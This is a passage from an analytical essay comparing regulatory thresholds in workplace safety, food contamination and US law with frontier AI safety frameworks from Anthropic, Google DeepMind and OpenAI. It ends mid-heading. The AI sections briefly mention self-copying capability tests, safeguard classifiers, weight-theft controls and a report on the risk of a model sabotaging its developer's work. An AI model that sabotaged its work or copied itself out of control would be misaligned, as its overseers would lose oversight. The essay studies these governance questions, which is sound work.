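| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk unless the burden is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Keep existing controls working |

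The middle zone is wide. Suppose each of 500 workers at a factory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed in an accident each year. On average, one will die every 20 years. A new guard that halved the risk would prevent one death every 40 years. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the guard is worth £50,000 a year. The factory must install it if it costs £40,000 a year, and can probably refuse if it costs £1 million. If it costs £100,000, engineers and inspectors must judge whether a cost of twice the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no fixed ratio for every case.

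These boundaries are guidelines, and the usual response at each level allows exceptions. HSE has explained in its work on nuclear power that limits need not be identical across industries. It describes its decision-making document as an account of how its own inspectors evaluate risks, and does not expect the average employer to read it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses the document widely anyway. A company that treats the middle zone as a pass mark has missed that zone's main requirement, which is to keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce the risk.

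The zones would not have settled Mrs Baker's case, because they concern death and she suffered a slight loss of hearing. But they show another way to write an official limit. The 1972 code called noise reduction below 90 dB(A) desirable, whereas an employer just below HSE's upper boundary must still justify leaving out any reasonable precaution.

### Breaking and following a rule in US law

American judges usually give more weight to a breach of a safety law than to compliance with it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the general position in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2010). Courts often follow the Restatement, although it does not bind them.

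Under the Restatement, breaking a statute without an excuse is itself negligence (negligence per se) if lawmakers designed the statute to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian need not prove that a careful driver would have stopped, but must still prove that the breach caused the injury. The driver may have an excuse, such as that stopping would have been more dangerous. Some US states treat a breach, particularly of a regulation, only as evidence of negligence. Since October 2013, workers in Britain have generally had to prove negligence even if their employer broke health and safety regulations.

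Under the Restatement, obeying a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a careful person would have done more. A US jury applying that rule to Mrs Baker's factory could have considered the 90-decibel limit and still agreed with Lord Kerr that the employer should have offered ear protectors. It could also have considered special knowledge like that of Courtaulds. But most injured US workers receive workers' compensation and cannot sue their own employer for negligence, so these rules matter more in claims against others, such as equipment makers.

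Whether an exposure breaches the limit may also depend on how regulators define the measurement. The US workplace noise limit is also 90 dB(A) over eight hours, but the permitted time halves for each extra 5 dB, rather than each extra 3 dB as in Britain. A US worker may therefore spend two hours a day at 100 dB(A) if the rest of the day is quiet. Under the British method, that exposure averages about 94 dB(A), well over the limit.

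Following the custom of an industry is likewise evidence of care under the Restatement, but not a complete defence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs towing coal barges lost them in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, although a set cost little. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

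Hand's reasoning supports Lord Kerr, since ear protectors were also cheap, available and effective against a known danger. But the knitting companies had a better defence than the tug owners, because they were following a limit recommended by a government committee of experts, not just copying their competitors.

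## Aflatoxin and benzene: when a number binds the regulator

Since 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a limit of 20 parts per billion (ppb) for aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces in corn, peanuts and some other crops. The agency described the limit as a guide to its own enforcement decisions, but in 1987 an appeals court ruled that the FDA was treating it as a binding rule and should therefore have consulted the public before adopting it. This dispute was about whether a regulator could depart from its own number, whereas Mrs Baker's case was about how far an employer could rely on an official one. In a 1980 case about benzene, which causes leukaemia, the Supreme Court rejected a stricter workplace limit because the regulator had not first found that the existing one left a significant risk.

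### The 20 ppb action level

Aflatoxin is a potent carcinogen that farmers cannot keep entirely out of their crops. According to the FDA's staff guide *Sec. 683.100 Action Levels for Aflatoxins in Animal Food* (2019), the agency chose an action level of 20 ppb, about 20 milligrams per tonne of corn, because of what its laboratories could measure and because it wanted to keep exposure as low as possible. The number did not mark a point at which the toxin became dangerous.

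The FDA's action level for aflatoxin is 20 ppb. By setting an action level, the agency essentially assures food producers that it will not ordinarily take enforcement action over smaller amounts, according to the Supreme Court's *Young v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1986). Corn above the level could be condemned. Under the FDA's *Sec. 555.400 Foods*, an older guide on human food, officials could recommend legal action only after a second analysis also showed more than 20 ppb and chemical tests confirmed the toxin's identity.

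For the 1980 harvest in North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia, the FDA announced that it would not act against corn with up to 100 ppb of aflatoxin if farmers fed it only to mature poultry and to mature livestock that were not producing milk. Feeding studies in the 1970s and 1980s showed that some animals could eat feed with more than 20 ppb without danger to themselves or to the people who ate them. Dairy cows, however, pass a form of aflatoxin into their milk.

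On several occasions the agency also let producers blend contaminated corn with cleaner corn. One tonne at 60 ppb and three tonnes at 4 ppb make four tonnes at 18 ppb. The blend is below the limit, but the total amount of aflatoxin is unchanged. If the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, blending spreads the same expected harm across more corn.

The FDA has since built higher levels into its standing policy for animal feed:

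| Intended use of the corn | Action level |
|---|---|
| Beef cattle in the last stage of fattening | 300 ppb |
| Pigs of 100 pounds or more in the last stage of fattening | 200 ppb |
| Breeding beef cattle, breeding pigs and mature poultry | 100 ppb |
| Young animals, dairy animals, pets and unknown uses | 20 ppb |

Blending contaminated corn does not exempt it from these levels. *Industry Notification Mycotoxins* (2024), from the grain trade association NGFA, warns that farmers may not feed corn at 250 ppb to breeding cattle even if they blend it down to 100 ppb.

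### What "shall" required

Two public-interest groups and a consumer sued the FDA over the 1980 exception. They argued that the agency had to set a formal tolerance before letting anyone ship corn containing aflatoxin across state lines. A tolerance, which is a regulation the FDA adopts after evidentiary hearings, has more legal force than an action level. Food that exceeds a tolerance is automatically "adulterated" and therefore illegal to ship. Without a tolerance, the FDA must prove that the food may injure health.

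Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the responsible cabinet secretary "shall promulgate regulations limiting the quantity" of an unavoidable contaminant "to such extent as he finds necessary for the protection of public health". If "to such extent as he finds necessary" qualifies "limiting the quantity", the agency must set a tolerance and may choose only the number. If it qualifies "shall", the agency may decide that no tolerance is necessary.

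An appeals court chose the first reading, and the Supreme Court reversed it 8–1. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor applied the test from *Chevron* (1984). Under that test, a court asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question and, if not, accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency. She granted that the challengers' reading might seem more natural, but she found the grammar ambiguous and the FDA's reading sensible.

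Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, saw no ambiguity. The disputed phrase comes directly after "limiting the quantity therein or thereon" and eight words after "shall". The FDA already had general power to make regulations, so a clause that merely allowed it to set tolerances would add nothing.

Stevens's reading fit the statute's grammar better, but the majority also relied on history. In 1954 Congress complained that setting tolerances for pesticides was too cumbersome and created a quicker procedure, but it didn't change how the FDA handled contaminants like aflatoxin. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* cited nearly 50 years of consistent practice. Stevens answered that the FDA had never explained in any detail why the statute allowed the practice.

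The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so a court interpreting such a sentence for the first time today would have to decide the meaning for itself.

### Whether the FDA had bound itself

The case then returned to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on a different question. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it, but it exempts general statements of policy. The FDA had not asked for comments on the 20 ppb level because it regarded action levels as statements of policy.

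In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit applied two criteria from an earlier case. It asked whether the action level had a binding effect and whether the level genuinely left officials free to exercise discretion. The court gave some weight to the agency's own label for the action level but far more to the wording the agency had used. In previous cases, the choice between "will" and "may" had been decisive.

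The FDA's wording counted against it. Its regulations used action levels to "define the level of contamination at which food will be deemed to be adulterated". The agency had told South Carolina's agriculture commissioner that any shipment above 20 ppb outside an approved blending plan would be subject to condemnation. It also expected producers to obtain exemptions, which they would hardly need if the limit did not bind them.

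The FDA's best argument was that showing corn contained more than 20 ppb would not be enough to win a case, because the agency would still have to prove adulteration. The judges accepted that this supported the agency, but they were "convinced that FDA has bound itself". The FDA had conceded that persuading a court to punish a producer for shipping corn below 20 ppb would be daunting. The number therefore restricted the agency's power to prosecute, even though it did not settle whether a producer had broken the law. The court held that the action level was invalid without public comment.

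Judge Kenneth Starr, dissenting on this point, would have asked only whether a number has the force of law in a later case. Since the FDA would have to support each prosecution with scientific evidence, he concluded that the action level had no such force. His test is simpler to apply, but few producers would ship corn at 25 ppb just to dispute the science in court, so an agency could steer a whole industry with a number that the public had never had a chance to challenge.

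All three judges rejected the challenge to blending. The FDA admitted that adding adulterated corn to clean corn makes the whole mixture adulterated, but the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had complete discretion not to prosecute and that courts could not review its choice. The action level gave producers whose corn was below 20 ppb some protection from the FDA, but consumers could not make the FDA act against corn above that level.

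### Keeping both the number and the discretion

In 1990 the FDA restated its position that action levels do not bind the courts, the industry or the agency itself. The 2019 guide repeats this and adds that officials may sometimes act below an action level or decline to act above one. The FDA's *CPG Sec 555.400 Aflatoxins in Human Food* (2021) also has a notice that its contents lack the force of law. The agency kept the 20 ppb level for human food.

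The action level still guides daily work. Under the 2019 guide, staff refer confirmed results above it to headquarters. Before acting on a lower result, an office must consider whether the FDA could prove adulteration and whether there are compelling reasons to try, and it must give similar thought to letting a higher result pass. This puts the action level somewhere between Schauer's rule of thumb and a true rule.

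If officials always follow a published number, a court may treat it as law and strike it down unless the agency used the proper procedure. Agencies can avoid this by letting officials waive the number, but the public is then less protected because nobody can hold the agency to it. The government's immunity for discretionary choices, which would probably have protected the FAA over the 737 MAX, also encourages agencies to keep that discretion.

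The FDA could have avoided the trade-off by inviting comments on the 20 ppb level and adopting it as a binding rule, without the hearings that a tolerance requires. But the limit would then have been harder to change after a bad harvest or a new feeding study.

### Benzene: from 10 parts per million to 1

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did try to make a binding rule. Since 1971 it had limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day. In 1978 it issued a standard cutting the limit to 1 ppm and adding an action level of 0.5 ppm. Between the two levels, employers would have had to measure benzene every three months and offer medical examinations twice a year. Above 1 ppm, they would also have had to change their plants or working methods to reduce exposure.

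Studies had linked leukaemia to high benzene exposures, but there was little evidence about exposures of 10 ppm or less. In a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers, three had died of leukaemia, when 0.2 deaths were expected. None of the three appeared to have been exposed to more than 9 ppm. By chance alone, only about one such group in 870 would have three or more leukaemia deaths. But all three workers had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens, and the researchers had found no leukaemia deaths among workers exposed to much more benzene. OSHA replied that it could not rule out benzene as the cause.

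This reply reflected OSHA's policy on carcinogens, which was a cannot-rule-out rule. Unless a level was proven safe, the agency assumed that no level was and set the limit as low as industry could manage without financial ruin. OSHA estimated that the standard would require employers to spend about $266 million on equipment and up to $205 million on first-year running costs, and would reduce exposure for 35,000 workers. The standard did not cover some 795,000 petrol station employees.

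### What counts as a significant risk

Five of the nine justices voted against the new limit, but for different reasons. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote the plurality opinion, the one with the most support among those five, in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. The Occupational Safety and Health Act defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens concluded that OSHA must find a workplace unsafe before issuing a standard, and that "safe" does not mean risk-free. The agency therefore had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not created a significant risk.

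Stevens also used OSHA's 0.5 ppm action level against it. On the agency's own assumptions, some workers exposed to less than that were in danger, yet it had not required medical examinations for them. He took this as a sign that OSHA itself was prepared to disregard insignificant risks.

Stevens gave two examples to show what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

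The two figures differ by a factor of a million, but the first is the risk from one drink and the second is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who took eight such drinks a day for 70 years would run a total risk of about 1 in 5,000, only five times smaller than the second figure. As with the seven weeks at Davis-Besse, a probability is hard to compare with a limit until both cover the same period.

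Stevens wrote that his requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket", so OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability. It could rely on the best available evidence and make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, then tighten the limit if the results showed it was too high.

OSHA might have met this test with evidence that it rejected. An industry witness had estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is 1 death per 90,000 workers a year, or a risk of 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. Actual exposures were often well below the old limit of 10 ppm, so a worker exposed at that limit for a whole career would have faced a higher risk, perhaps above 1 in 1,000. OSHA refused to rely on the estimate, partly because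 earlier deaths suggested it was too low.

### Marshall's dissent and the later limit

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four justices, accused the plurality of replacing Congress's policy with its own. Under the Act, OSHA must choose the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee suffers material harm. OSHA had found that benzene was dangerous even at 1 ppm and that the new limit would save lives, although nobody could yet calculate how many. Marshall argued that the plurality had placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers, the people the Act was meant to protect.

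Justice Lewis Powell agreed with Stevens that OSHA had not proved its case. But he thought the agency could rely on expert opinion where no reasonable numerical estimate was possible, which gave Marshall a majority on that point. Powell also went further than the plurality by calling for a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits, a requirement the Supreme Court rejected in a 1981 case about cotton dust. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to decide how much safety to require.

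Marshall's concern was justified in at least one industry. Medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills was more than a nuisance, and they unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers. But the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower exposure limits, according to a Justice Department brief.

The requirement delayed regulation of benzene but did not prevent it. In *In re United Steelworkers of America* (1986), the D.C. Circuit described it as undisputed that benzene "poses significant health risks". OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit in 1987, this time with a finding of significant risk. In the nine years between its first attempt and the 1987 rule, employers could lawfully expose workers to ten times that level.

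## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: thresholds that call for more testing, and a withdrawn promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful AI models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, partly because of competition. In between, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, not having shown that the model needed them but unable to rule it out. OSHA had reasoned similarly about benzene, but a court could overrule OSHA, whereas Anthropic was applying a policy it had written and could change. Google DeepMind sets an extra threshold below the level it considers dangerous, and tests a model more often once the model reaches that threshold.

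### The 2023 promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt only with catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without an AI model. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it met a numerical threshold by succeeding at 50% of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

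Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Anthropic had to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in method. If a new technique halves the compute needed for a given result, effective compute doubles. The tests were supposed to give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger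 the warning, but it would be tested again by 396 units, well below 600.

After a warning, Anthropic could continue training if it already had the containment measures for the next level, which were mainly protections against theft. Otherwise it had to pause training while it investigated whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, the pause would last until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed it, the company had to lock down the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

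The board of directors had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made sure the company followed the policy and reported to the board and the Trust every quarter. Anthropic also reserved the right to a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to threaten a global catastrophe.

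### A longer interval and a different burden of proof

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, after reviewing its compliance with the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy.

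Anthropic doubled the interval between tests to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing was too immature for anyone to calculate one. Both reasons are plausible, and a delay of three days did little harm. But Anthropic had missed its own deadline and was able to extend it without asking any regulator. It also turned the threshold for self-copying into a "checkpoint", which called for more testing and faster preparation instead of the stronger safeguards required by the first version.

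The new policy was stricter in another respect, because Anthropic now had to make the case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. If it could not, under the May 2025 version, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and had to share it with the board and the trust before a release.

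That version still required Anthropic to halt in some cases, though the company expected this to be rare. If the required safeguards weren't ready, the two officials could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures were available, the company would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the weights could not be secured, delete them. If a model still in training was at least as capable as one that already required the stronger security, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

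### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied the cannot-rule-out rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Testers had to compare what such people could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using what was online in 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year.

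Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed this threshold. In a passage of its announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the company said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" in the way it had been for every earlier model, and that it needed to study the matter further. It did rule out a need for the stronger ASL-4 safeguards on Opus 4 and for ASL-3 safeguards on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

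The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block those that could help someone build such weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, because the weights are so large that a thief copying them slowly would probably be noticed. Anthropic could remove the safeguards if further study showed that the model didn't need them.

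The Davis-Besse reactor was allowed to keep running because there was no proof that its nozzles were leaking. Anthropic also lacked proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it added safeguards before finishing its study. It had much less to lose from caution than FirstEnergy did, because it could add the safeguards and still sell the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already begun work on the safeguards because it expected a model to need them soon. It described the decision as proactive, although its own policy required the safeguards once it could not rule out the danger.

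Anthropic had made the requirements easier to meet shortly before they applied. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. On 14 May, about a week before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat did not warrant this protection.

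A commenter on a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, asked whether the company had technically kept its original commitment, since it had never found that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3. That defence is weak, because the 2023 policy required the next level's tests once a warning test was triggered, even without a definite finding. Still, a company can take the precautions for a threshold while avoiding other duties that apply only once it declares the threshold crossed.

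### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets lower alert thresholds for early-warning tests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, it or a successor might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Google then assesses how close the model is to that level and draws up a response plan.

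In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, at which it could assist significantly with high-impact attacks by cutting the resources they require by a factor of ten or more. Google kept the model available and responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

The alert threshold works like OSHA's action level for benzene. It gives Google time to prepare, and Google doesn't have to rely on a single uncertain score to separate safe models from dangerous ones. However, OSHA specified how often employers had to measure, while Google writes its own response plan. If several models in a row fall between the alert and the critical level, Google may also stop treating the alert as a warning, as happened with a modest leak at Davis-Besse.

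In the September 2025 version, Google kept the critical levels and added one for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews, previously tied to public releases, to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

### The Seoul commitments

Both companies had also made a broader promise in May 2024, when sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In the extreme, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

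The commitments are voluntary, and each company decides what level of risk is intolerable. In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published detailed safety information. Google said it was honouring them. Like the dispute over Lee County's flood insurance, this one was about missing information. Outsiders can check when a company published a document, but they can hardly accuse it of exceeding an intolerable level of risk unless it has defined that level in measurable terms.

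### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of what others did from what it recommended for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, which were stricter, a developer should make a strong argument for each capability threshold that its models would not significantly increase the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

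Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. A separate reason was that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved "overly rigid".

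The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
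- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither duty applies if one close competitor is careless, the case that worries Anthropic most. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In April 2026 it clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not give anyone else grounds to demand one.

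The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. Every three to six months, they must approve a risk report that explains why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report too. This is a stronger check than the 2025 version, which only required the officials to inform the board and the trust before a release. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report.

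In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi says that many close observers see the change as a broken promise. Some of them now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments, and many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. Thezvi also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

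Anthropic is right that a pause by one company would not stop the others, but its 2025 policy already allowed for this. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Competition therefore explains why Anthropic wanted an exception, but not why it had to give up the general pledge before any competitor had made the exception necessary.

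Google had made a similar reservation in its framework in February 2025, saying that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. If every company waits for the others, none has to stop. Negligence law gives less weight to what competitors do, as in the ruling against the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy makes no exception based on what competitors do. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with that promise unless the company regards a risk as tolerable because others would create it anyway.

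A strict pledge gives a company a strong reason to decide that no threshold has been crossed. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic can be more candid about this when the admission doesn't force it to stop.

The withdrawal also matters outside the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that such frameworks were a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A law that makes companies keep their published promises protects the public less when those promises weaken. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to judge every leading developer's safety case, and others have since proposed limits that would bind all of these developers.

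### Doubling the pace of AI research

For now, Anthropic uses a numerical test for AI research to decide whether a model is "highly capable". It chose this field because AI systems are already strong in it and because faster AI research could bring every other danger closer. A model meets the test when Anthropic determines that it could bring about, in one year, the AI progress that would take two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

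The May 2025 policy included a numerical version of this test. Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had added a further 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after the main training had added another 3-fold. Multiplying these figures gives about 35-fold growth in effective compute a year, or 1,225-fold (35 × 35) over two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

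The last of the three factors was an informal estimate. If it were really 2 instead of 3, normal growth would be about 24-fold a year and the threshold would fall to about 550-fold. Growth of 800-fold in a year would then meet the test but fall short of Anthropic's figure.

In April 2026 Anthropic explained that the test in version 3.0 meant a doubling in the overall pace at which AI capabilities advance. Some readers had taken it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is easier to reach. On the 2025 figures, better methods account for 8.4-fold growth a year (2.8 × 3) and compute for the rest. If AI made researchers twice as productive, and methods therefore improved twice as fast, methods would contribute about 71-fold and total growth would be about 296-fold. Because growth compounds, that is only 1.6 times the normal pace. If compute kept growing as before, methods would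 have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace.

Anthropic also previously had a lower threshold, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Many of the automated tests had become too easy for the model. On one task, an experimental setup achieved a 427-fold speed-up, while Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. The company therefore relied heavily on staff impressions, including a survey of 16 people. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

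thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but argued that the process for making such decisions "is breaking down" and could not be trusted to get the right answer for Opus 5. Two weeks after the determination, Anthropic published version 3.0, which no longer included the entry-level threshold.

### The findings for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. It judged the model against two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and against the test for AI research. The descriptions of CB-1 and CB-2 below come from version 3.0, but Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 to fit the danger it had in mind more closely.

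| Threshold | Ability described | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon | Treated as reached |
| CB-2 | Significantly helping groups such as expert-backed teams to make novel weapons, with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19 | Not reached |
| AI research | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Not reached |

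For CB-2, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) relies largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that had not reached that level. Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly and still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1, which limited the newer model's ability to replace scarce human experts. The comparison is reasonable evidence if Anthropic judged the earlier model correctly, but any mistake in that judgment would carry over to Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it used for two other recent models.

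Anthropic reported that the model was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research but far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. It said its own measurements did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops models. The words "sustained" and "AI-attributable" make the test harder to meet, because they exclude brief bursts of progress and faster progress that came from hiring more people or buying more chips. To separate the effect of AI from other causes, Anthropic must estimate how fast it would have advanced without AI, which nobody can observe.

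The burden of proof has also shifted since Opus 4. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could make a convincing case that the model was well below it. Under version 3.0, the research threshold takes effect when Anthropic determines that a model could double the pace. Measurements that show no doubling are now enough, whereas Anthropic would previously also have had to show that they would have detected one. Its finding that the model is far from replacing researchers is some evidence that the model is well below the threshold, but it is a judgment about what the model can do, not a measurement of the pace.

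Anthropic said that external testing had produced results consistent with its finding. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. METR drafted the summary of its work, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

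## GPT-5.3-Codex: a published threshold under California's law

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. The company treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework required for a model at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can work alone for long periods. A California law that took effect in January requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which had previously been voluntary.

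### Two levels and one decision-maker

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each field, OpenAI describes two levels in words. A model is High if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, where severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

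In cybersecurity, a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them. This threshold contains no number. OpenAI runs automated tests with passing scores set in advance, called "indicative thresholds", but a passing score only informs a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

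An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. It also assesses whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members to one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

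OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Suppose another company sells a model that automates attacks and does not monitor its users. OpenAI could relax its own monitoring, but only if it had rigorously confirmed the facts and judged that relaxing would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit the exception, but the advisory group also considers rivals' models when it first decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without anyone invoking the exception or announcing a change.

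### High without proof

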